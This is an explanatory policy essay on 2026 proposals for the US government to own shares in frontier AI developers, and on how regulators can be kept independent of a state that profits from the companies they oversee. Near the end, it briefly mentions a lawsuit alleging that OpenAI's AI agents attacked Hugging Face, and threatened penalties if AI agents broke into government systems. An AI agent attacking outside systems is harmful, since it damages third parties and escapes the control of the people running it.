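Three proposals in 2026 would make the US government a part-owner of the companies that build frontier AI models, not just of their suppliers. OpenAI discussed giving the government a small share of itself, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to take half of every large AI company, and President Trump said he might want a stake without saying how big. Sanders thinks public shares would strengthen oversight because shareholders can vote. Critics think public shares would weaken oversight because the government would profit from regulating the companies leniently.

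### What each proposal would do

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, privately pitched a government stake to officials well before Sanders went public, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In April, OpenAI publicly proposed a "public wealth fund" to give citizens a share in AI's growth. In early July, the *Financial Times* reported that Altman was discussing a 5% stake and wanted other leading developers to give the same, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* (Free Press Journal) describes the offer as a donation of between 1% and 5%, so taxpayers would pay nothing. The talks were at a very early stage. *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios) reports that one possibility was to put the shares into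 Trump accounts, the savings accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, so that households would own them instead of an agency.

Sanders's far more detailed bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from large AI models, AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, or advanced robots. Each company would issue new shares until the Treasury held 50% of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, leaving its existing owners with half the company. The new shares would come from every class in proportion, so founders could not keep control through special shares with extra votes. Whenever the company later issued shares, even to its own staff, it would have to give the government an equal number. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split them from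 its AI business.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would vote the government's shares and appoint as many directors to each company's board as those shares allowed. The president would choose its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Their goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. The public directors could pursue these goals at the expense of the company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

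Trump has spoken about public stakes only in general terms. On 5 June he said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and make the public a partner. Vice President JD Vance said Trump liked the idea of giving Americans a stake but preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

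### What has happened since July

By the start of October, none of this had produced a stake. In an interview with *TIME* on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading developers. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had with Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), so OpenAI's closest rival had evidently not taken up Altman's suggestion.

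Sanders's bill has one sponsor, and the last action listed on BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, is its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

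Sanders's plan needs Congress because only Congress can impose a tax. It is less clear whether OpenAI's offer does. The Commerce Department got its Intel shares in exchange for grants that Congress had already approved. No such law covers a gift from OpenAI, and according to Axios, a deal would probably need one. An agency might find a way to accept donated shares, but it could not pay the dividends to citizens on its own, because the Constitution forbids spending Treasury money that Congress has not appropriated. Trump accounts would not avoid the need for Congress, because the law that created them limits them to index funds. Trump ordered a plan for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but nobody had set one up by June 2026, according to Columbia Gorge News.

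### The case that ownership corrupts oversight

Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, sees a "built-in conflict of interest" when a government owns part of a company it regulates. Strada's *The Shareholder President* illustrates the conflict with an imaginary company, ChemCo. The government becomes ChemCo's largest shareholder, and the president boasts about the rising share price. A whistleblower then tells the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, that ChemCo has hidden evidence that its best-selling cleaning product causes cancer. When the SEC starts to investigate, a ChemCo executive complains to the White House. The president, who faces an election in a few months, tells the SEC's chairman to drop the case or be fired. The SEC closes the investigation, and people keep using the product.

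Strada, a law lecturer, argues that a government with a large stake in an AI company is a regulator, an investor and a politician at once. It might go easy on the company to protect the share price. It might also pressure the company to serve the president's interests, or the company might offer favours unprompted.

Strada considers some public stakes less dangerous than others. During the financial crisis of 2008–09, the government took 77.9% of the voting stock of AIG, an insurer, and 34% of Citigroup's. But Congress had authorised those rescues and set up several bodies to oversee them, and officials intended to sell as soon as they could. The Intel deal had none of these limits. The heads of the SEC also had legal protection from dismissal in 2008, so a chairman could listen to the president without having to change course. Strada was writing while the Supreme Court considered whether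 Congress may give such protection, and expected the court to rule that it may not.

Others emphasise the damage to the companies. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in 2025 that government ownership would push Intel to make decisions for political instead of commercial reasons and could put its rivals at a disadvantage. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, fears that a government with half the shares would make sure the companies never failed. Sanders's bill bars the new fund from rescuing them, but Congress could still do so with other money. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, objected instead that nationalisation would merge companies with the state and could lead to a Chinese-style system for monitoring citizens. That danger has little to do with lenient regulation and grows with the government's control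 over a company.

### The case for a public veto

Sanders wants to give the public "the ability to stand up and say no", as quoted in Roll Call. A regulator usually has to wait for a law that defines what a company may not do, and the company can lobby against that law or challenge it in court. A shareholder with half the votes can object to a plan before the company acts on it, without needing a new law for each new danger. Sanders's example is decisions that would put large numbers of people out of work. No federal agency can stop a company from selling a product for that reason, but a board of directors can. Tucker and Wilkins make a similar argument for public equity in general, that voting shares provide a direct check on companies that regulation does not.

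Sanders also argues that the public has already earned its half. AI companies trained their models on books, journalism, code and conversations that millions of people produced, mostly without paying them. At June 2026 valuations, the fund would hold about $7 trillion in shares, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office. Paying out 5% of that each year would give every American a little over $1,000.

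### Sharing the gains without control

Altman's case for a small stake separates financial benefit from regulatory power. He has argued that a public financial stake is the best way to share AI's gains, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). He has also written that elected representatives must make the rules for the technology. On this view, officials could regulate as before, because a small holding without votes would give them no control over the company and too little money to influence their decisions.

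Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, share the senator's aims but prefer "public AI", an approach they have long advocated in which governments build and run their own models as an alternative to the companies' products. This would avoid giving the government an interest in OpenAI's share price. But it would also make the government a developer, and somebody would have to regulate its models. The Department of Energy's record of judging the safety of its own reactors gives reason to doubt that the government would regulate itself well.

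A tax paid in cash is a simpler way to share the gains. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, responded to OpenAI's offer with "JUST. TAX. THEM." A tax gives the public money without giving the government votes, board seats or shares whose price a president can claim credit for. It would not satisfy Sanders, because it would not give anyone the power to block a company's decisions.

### What votes could stop

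With exactly half the votes, Sanders's commission could defeat any motion, but it could not pass one if all the other shareholders voted against it. In practice it would usually win, because some of them would not vote. But shareholders vote on directors and mergers, and hardly ever on whether to release a product, so the commission would have to use its veto through the board. Months before a launch, a public director could ask what the safety tests had found. The director could also vote to delay the launch without proving that anyone had broken a law. The Commerce Department had to stretch export law to get Anthropic's Fable withdrawn, so a public director would give the government real additional power over the companies the bill covers.

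The effect of a public stake on oversight would depend on what managers told the directors. The German state of Lower Saxony holds about a fifth of the votes in Volkswagen and has two seats on its supervisory board. Yet Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, until American researchers and regulators exposed it in 2015. The state's votes have had more influence when jobs were at risk. When Volkswagen considered closing German factories in 2024, the state's premier opposed it, and the company dropped its plans for immediate closures. The unions probably influenced that decision more, since employees fill half the seats on the board. Still, the contrast suggests that a government veto would be better at protecting jobs than at catching hidden dangers.

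One clause of the bill could also undermine its main purpose. It forbids the commission from using its votes in competing companies to coordinate their competitive conduct, or in any way that has that effect. The clause is meant to stop a common owner from fixing prices, but when a company releases a model is competitive conduct too. If the commission voted to make OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wait six months, one of them could argue in court that this was illegal coordination. The commission could delay one company for reasons particular to that company, but its competitors would then gain an advantage. Slowing the whole industry, which is one of the things Sanders most wants, would probably still take a law or a regulator.

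The veto could also weaken regulation from outside. If public directors approved a release that later caused harm, federal regulators would be investigating a decision by the government's own appointees. The Atomic Energy Commission had similar trouble judging its own salt mine. The AI commission would also have five goals, which on Tirole's theory makes drift or slack more likely. Sanders's case would look much stronger if a public director somewhere stopped a dangerous product that managers wanted to sell and no regulator could have blocked, and weaker if public directors approved such a product and regulators then hesitated to act.

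### How much money is at stake

If OpenAI is worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $50 billion, which the federal government spends in less than three days. The government already has a larger interest in the company's profits because it taxes them at 21%. If OpenAI makes an extra $100 in profit and pays the full rate, the government gets $21. A 5% stake would also give it a claim on about $4 of the remaining $79, for a total of about $25. With a 50% stake, the total would be about $60. OpenAI is losing money, so for now these are claims on future profits, but the money from a 5% stake would probably add little to the bias that taxes already create.

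Sanders's $7 trillion fund is different because it is worth roughly as much as the federal government spends in a year. His office says the companies would bear the loss if their value fell. The government would not lose any money it had invested, but people who had come to expect $1,000 a year would notice a smaller payment. The bill itself cites Alaska's oil fund, which paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 a year later.

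The source of the $1,000 is also uncertain. Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, but admitted that many AI companies are not yet profitable. The commission would therefore have a strong reason to want profits soon, and releasing a new model is one of the quickest ways to make them. Its directors could still put safety first, but every household in the country would have a small financial reason to prefer profits.

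### Credit for the share price

In Strada's story, the president protects ChemCo because of an election, with little thought for the treasury. Trump's remarks about Intel suggest that this political motive is the right thing to worry about. When *TIME* asked him about AI companies, he said the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by early July, although other chipmakers' shares had also risen. A president who has claimed credit for a rising share price has something to lose politically when it falls, and he can boast about a 5% stake almost as easily as a 50% stake. Removing the shares' voting rights would not reduce this incentive, nor would giving the shares to households, especially through accounts that bear the president's name.

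It is harder to say how much a stake would add. Trump already presents American AI as a national triumph, and in the same interview he repeated his view that regulation could put AI companies out of business. He would probably resist strict rules for OpenAI even if the government never owned a share. But he also threatened AI companies with penalties if their agents broke into government systems, so his support has limits.

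OpenAI's offer has raised suspicions that the company was trying to win favour, but the timing is poor evidence that it did so. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move". When the news broke on 2 July, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. OpenAI received permission for a broad launch six days later. However, the company had been discussing a stake with officials for more than a year, according to Free Press Journal, and Anthropic, which had offered nothing, got its own models back on 1 July.

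If the government's financial interest biases officials, they should be more lenient with a company it half owns than with one in which it owns 5%. If the desire for political credit biases them instead, the size of the stake should matter little, and they should be most lenient shortly before elections and towards the companies the president mentions most. An SEC investigation of Intel that went ahead while the president was praising its shares would suggest that Strada is too pessimistic.

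### Owning one developer or all of them

If the government owned part of OpenAI alone, it would gain whenever OpenAI took customers from Anthropic. A tax on profits creates no such preference, because the government collects it from both. Altman's suggestion that every leading developer give 5% would remove most of this problem among those companies, but the government would still have a reason to favour them over newcomers, foreign companies and people who give models away. Sanders's bill would have a similar effect, because companies with sales below $200 million would remain entirely private.

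The financial crisis offers a partial test. The Treasury took about 61% of General Motors (GM) in 2009 and sold its last shares in December 2013. Some GM cars had a faulty ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. Federal car-safety officials considered opening a formal investigation in 2010 but decided not to. GM recalled the cars in February 2014, two months after the government sold its last shares, and its compensation fund later linked the fault to 124 deaths. Government ownership may have weakened oversight, but the same agency had also declined to investigate in 2007, when the government owned none of GM, and the company had kept important information from it.

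The agency was also pursuing Toyota, one of GM's main rivals, over cars that accelerated unexpectedly. In February 2010 the transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, told owners of recalled Toyotas to stop driving them, but withdrew the remark the same day. Toyota paid a record fine that spring. Some people suspected that the government was protecting GM, but Toyota admitted in 2014 that it had misled the public about the defects, so much of the severity was probably deserved. Neither case shows that ownership changed a decision, though a moderate bias could easily go unnoticed in two cases. The government had also always planned to sell its GM shares, whereas nobody has promised to sell a stake in an AI company.

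A stake in OpenAI alone is the arrangement most likely to cause harm, but it would also make a better test. If every developer gave 5% at once, researchers would have no American company left for comparison. If only OpenAI did, they could compare how long its models and Anthropic's waited for government approval before and after the gift, and what officials demanded when testers found similar flaws in both. If OpenAI's waits became shorter and Anthropic's did not, King and Strada would have good evidence for their view. If the gap stayed the same through several releases, Altman could fairly say that a small stake does no harm.

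## How could a state with money in AI keep its regulators separate?

A government that owns part of an AI company can make its safety regulator harder to overrule by moving it away from the ministers who want the company to succeed. It can also give those ministers less reason to overrule the regulator by limiting what the shares earn and who controls them. And it can leave some of the policing to bodies it doesn't control, such as courts and state governments. Most of these designs already exist, though usually in industries other than AI.

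### Moving the regulator further away

The weakest design keeps promotion and regulation in one agency but gives them to different staff, with separate managers and often separate offices and computer systems. The Atomic Energy Commission tried this in 1961, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology does it today with its share deals and its model tests. In formal hearings, American law also generally bars an employee who investigates or prosecutes a company from helping to decide its case. But that rule exempts the agency's heads, who settle serious disagreements. However well an agency separates its junior staff, a few senior officials still handle both jobs. At the Minerals Management Service, as Carrigan and Poole describe it, they were the only people who dealt with both revenue and offshore operations.

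A somewhat stronger design gives the regulator its own head and staff but leaves it under the minister who also holds the shares. The American offshore bureaus worked this way from 2011 to 2026. The minister can still overrule the regulator, but has to overrule a named official who may object or resign.

Governments can strengthen this design by making the minister act in public. In Germany, if the competition authority blocks a merger, the economics minister can permit it only through a formal procedure and must publish the reasons. In March 2016 the minister, Sigmar Gabriel, allowed the supermarket chain Edeka to buy a smaller rival, mainly to protect jobs. The chairman of the commission that had advised against the merger resigned in protest. In July a court suspended the permission, partly because Gabriel had held private talks with the companies. The procedure didn't stop the minister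 from favouring a company, but it allowed critics to challenge his decision.

The strongest of these designs is an independent commission funded by industry fees, whose members serve fixed, staggered terms. Members of Japan's nuclear regulator have fixed terms and legal protection from dismissal, and the regulator kept Tepco's largest plant closed against a prime minister's wishes.

Carrigan and Poole cite research which found that more independent competition authorities in the EU investigate and punish more cases. This suggests that legal independence changes what regulators do, although more cases are not necessarily better ones. They also cite evidence that companies invest more under independent regulators, probably because a new government cannot suddenly change the rules. An AI developer might therefore benefit from a regulator that even its allies in government cannot direct.

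A legally independent regulator can still give way to pressure. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decides its cases without ministers, but in January 2025 its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, stepped down after the government decided that the authority was doing too little for economic growth. His temporary replacement had once run Amazon's British business.

### The president's power of dismissal

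In the United States, most regulators have probably lost the protection against dismissal that made their commissions independent. That protection rested on a case that began in 1933, when President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The law allowed dismissal only for specified failings, and Roosevelt alleged none. Humphrey died a few months later, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

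In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. But in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it sided with the executor of a dismissed FTC commissioner, reasoning that the FTC's work mostly resembled that of a court or a legislature, so its members used no executive power and did not have to answer to the president. For the next ninety years, that reasoning protected the heads of many other agencies from being dismissed at will.

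In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority considered the FTC's work plainly executive, since the agency writes binding rules, sues companies and enforces about 80 statutes. It held that the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses executive power, because the Constitution gives that power to the president alone.

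The majority also argued that voters can punish a president, but not a commissioner, for a bad decision. But voters can only blame a president for overruling a regulator if they find out about it. The majority also said that an agency independent of the president often just becomes more obedient to Congress. The history of nuclear power gives this some support, since the congressional committee that oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission championed the industry as eagerly as anyone.

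The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitution does not mention the president's power to remove officials, and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice. The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove the members of dozens of agencies without cause. Those agencies very likely include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of whose members Trump dismissed in 2025. An AI safety commission that could order a company to withhold a model would be in the same position, because the Court treats enforcing a law against private parties as executive work.

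Neither of the two possible exceptions would help an AI regulator much. The first is the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court ruled in favour of Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' legal protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling that the administration had failed to let Cook argue her case. On either reading, a new AI agency has no such tradition to rely on.

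The other possible exception is for specialised courts outside the main judicial system, such as the Tax Court, whose status the justices left open. Congress could try letting an AI tribunal of this kind make the final decision on whether to delay a model. But the dissenters doubted that the majority's reasoning allowed an exception for such courts, so a legal challenge to the tribunal might succeed.

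Separate funding does little to protect a regulator if the government can dismiss its head and appoint someone who doesn't want to spend the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of an annual vote in Congress. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the bureau's director at will. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who wanted a much smaller bureau, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau did not need its next payment. Congress later cut the bureau's maximum funding from 12% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5%.

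### Keeping the shares at a distance

The best-known rule for governments that own companies comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Its *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) call for governments to clearly separate the part that owns companies from the parts that set the conditions those companies operate in, especially their regulators. Ideally, one body should hold all the government's shares.

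The OECD has applied the rule to the Philippines, calling for a review of state companies that have both commercial and regulatory duties, according to BusinessWorld. The state gambling company there, for example, runs casinos and licenses competing ones. The US Commerce Department doesn't follow the rule either, because it holds shares in Intel and controls Intel's exports. But the guidelines are voluntary and apply mainly to companies that a state controls, so a 5% stake in an AI developer would normally fall outside them.

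Britain tried arm's-length ownership after the 2008 financial crisis, when the government acquired 84% of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and 43% of Lloyds. It created UK Financial Investments (UKFI), a company owned by the Treasury but run by its own board, to manage the shares commercially and keep ministers out of the banks' daily business. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) concluded that the arrangement had failed and that the government had interfered in both banks, particularly RBS, sometimes directly and sometimes apparently through UKFI. The commission predicted that people would increasingly see UKFI as a "fig leaf" for government control. It recommended closing the company because it doubted that more independence would end the interference.

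The government disagreed. Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Bill Debate* (2013) records a minister telling the House of Lords that the government still valued UKFI's work. A year later, in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014), UKFI's executive chairman, James Leigh-Pemberton, said that it did operate at arm's length, in that it determined its own day-to-day operations. By that definition, ministers could still make the large decisions, such as when to sell. UKFI later merged into UK Government Investments, another Treasury-owned company.

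The best-known political pressure on RBS concerned pay and lending. In January 2012, for example, its chief executive, Stephen Hester, gave up a bonus of nearly £1 million after a public outcry. Regulators did not obviously go easy on the bank. In June 2013 the Bank of England's new supervisory arm found that five British lenders were short of £27.1 billion in capital in total, half of it at RBS. Arm's-length ownership seems to have done little to protect the bank from politicians, but a fairly independent regulator still made demands that were expensive for the state.

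Lloyds faced far less political interference than RBS. The parliamentary commission noted that Lloyds had largely avoided the public's anger about pay, and the government also owned a smaller share of Lloyds. A famous AI developer would probably attract as much political attention as RBS did, even if the government owned only 5% of it.

A government can also change the kind of stake it owns. During the same crisis, as Strada recounts, the US government bought $200 billion of preferred shares and warrants in 707 financial institutions, and $20 billion of non-voting preferred shares in Bank of America. Taking away votes makes it harder for officials to run a company, but doesn't change what the treasury earns from it. Preferred shares reduce the conflict more, because they usually pay a fixed dividend, so the treasury gains little when profits rise. Warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary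 shares later at a set price, restore some of the conflict.

The form of the shares matters less if the government also supports the company in other ways. *When the State Joins the Cap Table* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a deal in which the Pentagon bought $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, a rare earths producer. The Pentagon also guaranteed a minimum price for ten years and lent the company $150 million.

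A government can also spread its money across many companies. Iqbal values a 5% stake in OpenAI at $42.6 billion, using the company's March 2026 valuation. If a delayed release reduced OpenAI's value by 2%, the treasury would lose about $850 million on paper. If it instead held the same amount in a broad fund with 2% of its money in OpenAI, it would lose about $17 million. Norway's oil fund goes further by investing only abroad, so it seldom owns part of a company regulated mainly in Norway. The United States could hardly copy this, since most of the leading AI developers are American.

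A fixed date for selling its stake limits how long a state's conflict of interest lasts. In 2020 Germany bought 20% of the airline Lufthansa to rescue it during the pandemic. It agreed to sell by October 2023 and not to use its votes on routine matters at shareholder meetings. It sold its last shares early, in September 2022. But a planned sale can make the conflict worse until the sale is complete, as it did with Europe's telephone companies.

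The American rescues of 2008–09 had no fixed exit date, but Congress placed other limits on them. It released the money in stages. It created a board to review the Treasury's decisions, a panel to report to Congress every thirty days, and a special inspector general to investigate how officials and companies used the money. It also required its auditors at the GAO to monitor the programme. Strada points out that Congress wrote the law in a panic and largely prevented courts from reviewing what the Treasury did.

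Officials added limits of their own. Three outside trustees held the government's shares in the insurer AIG, and the Obama administration promised to vote its General Motors shares only on major matters, such as choosing directors. But these limits did not bind members of Congress. In 2009 Representative Barney Frank, who chaired the committee overseeing the bank rescues, persuaded General Motors to delay closing a warehouse in his district.

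### Checks outside the national executive

A president cannot dismiss a state's attorney general, so state laws can continue to apply when federal officials lose interest in enforcement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report such incidents within 72 hours. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company that size could easily pay the fine, so bad publicity will probably matter more.

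Illinois has added a requirement for large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can discover that a company ignored its own safety framework, but the quality of an audit depends on the auditor's willingness to challenge a client. Wirecard's auditors, for example, approved its accounts for years. None of the three state laws requires a developer to get state approval before releasing a model.

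Outside evaluators can see more than a state official can, but they have less legal power. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees' and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These evaluators can publish a warning but cannot stop a release, and they have access only because the companies agreed to it, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to enter a bank and see its records.

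A court can't order a company to do anything until somebody sues. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company's inadequate safeguards led to an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). In such a case, a state can ask a judge to restrain the company before trial if it can show that serious harm is likely. A private citizen who merely feared a model would find it much harder to bring a case, because federal judges require a concrete injury.

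US states also have bargaining power when a company needs their consent. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to restructure after it accepted several conditions, including one that let a safety committee of its parent foundation halt the release of a model. The committee is still part of OpenAI, but a US president cannot dismiss its members.

Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, threatens the state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a federal law overriding many of them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. New York had opened registration for developers by November 2026. Congress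 could still override all three states' laws, and if the federal government owned shares in AI developers, it would also have a financial reason to support doing so.

### Who could lift a 90-day hold?

Suppose the treasury owns 5% of an AI developer. A safety agency tests the developer's new model and wants to delay its release for 90 days while the developer fixes a dangerous flaw. Suppose also that Congress has given the agency clear power to order the delay, which no American regulator has today.

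| Design | Who could lift the hold | How easily |
|---|---|---|
| Separate staff in one agency | The agency's head | In a day, perhaps without anyone outside noticing |
| Separate agency under the same minister | The minister | In days, though the regulator may object publicly |
| American commission after *Trump v. Slaughter* | The president, by dismissing members until the rest agree | In days or weeks, and in public |
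| Commission with protected members, as in Japan | The commission, a court or the legislature | With difficulty, unless a judge acts quickly |
| Delay ordered by a court at a state's request | That court or a higher one | Only with a legal argument |

The table omits arm's-length ownership, non-voting shares and exit dates because they don't take away anyone's power to lift the hold. They only make the people with that power less eager to use it, and they do little to reduce the desire for political credit.

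The American commission's independence depends largely on the rules Congress writes. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could limit a president's control by requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or a supermajority vote. Without a quorum rule, if a five-member commission imposed the hold by three votes to two, the president could dismiss the three and let the other two lift it.

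A quorum would help only if the law also said what happens when the commission cannot act. If developers could release a model unless the commission objected, a president could prevent future holds by dismissing enough members to break the quorum. But if the law imposed a 90-day wait and required four of the five members to agree to end it early, dismissing two would leave too few to do so. Replacements would normally need the Senate's consent, which often takes months, and the main law on temporary appointments does not cover independent commissions of this kind. If a single official ran the agency, the president could usually appoint an acting head immediately.

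American merger law works partly like this. Companies planning a large merger have to notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, unless officials end the wait early. A similar rule for AI models would stay in force even if the regulators were dismissed, though a president might argue in court that it interferes with executive power. But it would be less flexible than a regulator's order. If testers found on day 89 that the flaw was still there, a commission without a quorum could not extend the delay.

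### What separation costs

Separating the roles can make both groups less competent. Carrigan and Poole write that before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, proposals to reform the Minerals Management Service all aimed to make its revenue and offshore staff work more closely, because their separation had made the agency bad at collecting money. An AI regulator would also struggle to find staff, since few people can test a frontier model well. Some scholars recommend restricting staff from moving between agencies to keep political influence out of a regulator, but that would leave even fewer people to recruit.

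Decisions also become slower. A 90-day wait for every powerful model would delay the safe ones too, including models that help companies find and fix security flaws before criminals use them. Quorum rules can stop an agency from acting at all. The Federal Election Commission needs four votes for most enforcement decisions, so it could no longer punish anyone for breaking campaign finance law when it fell to three members in spring 2025, after Trump dismissed one and others left.

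Finally, an independent regulator may run short of money, because no minister has a strong interest in defending its budget. Carrigan and Poole report that some scholars think such neglect has left the Securities and Exchange Commission unable to do its job properly. Charging developers fees would help, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. If five developers paid equal fees and one closed or moved abroad, the regulator would lose a fifth of its fee income unless the law made the other four pay more.

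## Can an international agreement require separation?

A legislature can undo most of these designs with a new law, and the US Interior Department merged its offshore bureaus by order alone. A treaty might make such changes harder, because other countries would have a right to object. Nuclear law already includes such a treaty.

The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) is a treaty of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation of governments that promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons. It followed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which spread fallout from a Soviet reactor across Europe. The Convention came into force in October 1996, and nearly every country with a nuclear power plant belongs to it. It covers only civil power plants on land, so military reactors are exempt.

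### What Article 8 requires

Article 8 requires each member to give its regulator enough authority, expertise, staff and money. Each member must also take "the appropriate steps to ensure an effective separation between the functions" of the regulator and those of any body "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy." The word "utilization" extends the duty to state-owned companies that run reactors. But Article 8 does not require an independent regulator, and because it separates only functions, a government can argue that it complies even if its regulator and its promoter report to the same minister.

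The IAEA's safety standards are more demanding. They call for a regulator that can make safety decisions without pressure from other government departments. If a department runs a reactor itself, the regulator must be separate from that department. But a country that has not adopted the standards has to follow them only in projects the IAEA assists. The Convention's preamble also commits members to principles rather than detailed standards.

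Members enforce Article 8 by reviewing each other. At least every three years, each government reports on how it is meeting its duties, and the others question it at a meeting. The discussions are confidential, so officials may well speak more frankly. The public summary needs consensus, so a government can resist a sentence that embarrasses it. Two members that disagree about what the Convention means must consult each other, but no court can settle the matter and nobody can impose a penalty. The preamble calls the treaty an "incentive Convention", and some governments might have refused to join one with penalties. The IAEA also sends teams of foreign regulators to review a country's arrangements, but only when its government invites them.

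### Japan and India

Japan had belonged to the Convention for more than fourteen years when the reactors at Fukushima melted down, and its main nuclear regulator had been part of the industry ministry throughout that time. An IAEA team that visited in 2007 concluded that the regulator was effectively independent of the officials who promoted nuclear power, though it suggested that Japan make this clearer in its legislation. The problem was therefore worse than a lack of penalties, because the reviewers had examined the arrangement and accepted it.

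India joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 2005. The government had created its Atomic Energy Regulatory Board by executive order in 1983 and could have abolished it the same way. The board reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also ran the Department of Atomic Energy. That department owned the company that operated the country's power reactors. In 2015 an IAEA team recommended that India make the board independent by law, and India took another ten years to give it any basis in statute.

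It did so in *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act* (2025). *No Compromise on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in the government magazine New India Samachar, emphasises that the board can now shut down any plant that fails to meet safety standards. *Plug the oversight gaps* (Mahesshwari and Sahoo, 2026) acknowledges that the board can also write regulations without the government's prior approval. The government can remove members only for listed reasons, such as insolvency, a conflict of interest or abuse of office, which on paper gives them more protection than most American commissioners now have.

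But "Central Government" in the Act means the Department of Atomic Energy. The department therefore appoints the board's members, on the advice of a committee that the Atomic Energy Commission sets up. Members serve for three years and the department decides whether to extend their terms, which gives those who want to stay a reason to avoid displeasing it. Appeals against the board's decisions go first to a council chaired by the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, according to Toppo (2025), in *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill*. The director of the country's main nuclear research centre also sits on the council. Further appeals go to the electricity tribunal, which is outside the nuclear establishment. The board has also relied heavily on the department for its staff, according to Deccan Herald's *Can AERB power India's nuclear ambition*.

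Opposition parties, scientists and civil society groups warned that the law would weaken the regulator's independence, according to Down To Earth's *India’s SHANTI Nuclear Bill triggers fears of safety, liability dilution*. That seems too harsh, because the old board had even less protection. Mahesshwari and Sahoo more accurately call the new design "cautious and executive-centric". The design is also unfinished, because the Act takes effect only on dates the government announces, and the department was still consulting on its draft rules in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*.

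Investors probably did more than the IAEA's reviewers to bring about the change. The same Act allows private companies to build and run reactors, and they would not want a regulator that answers to their state-owned competitor.

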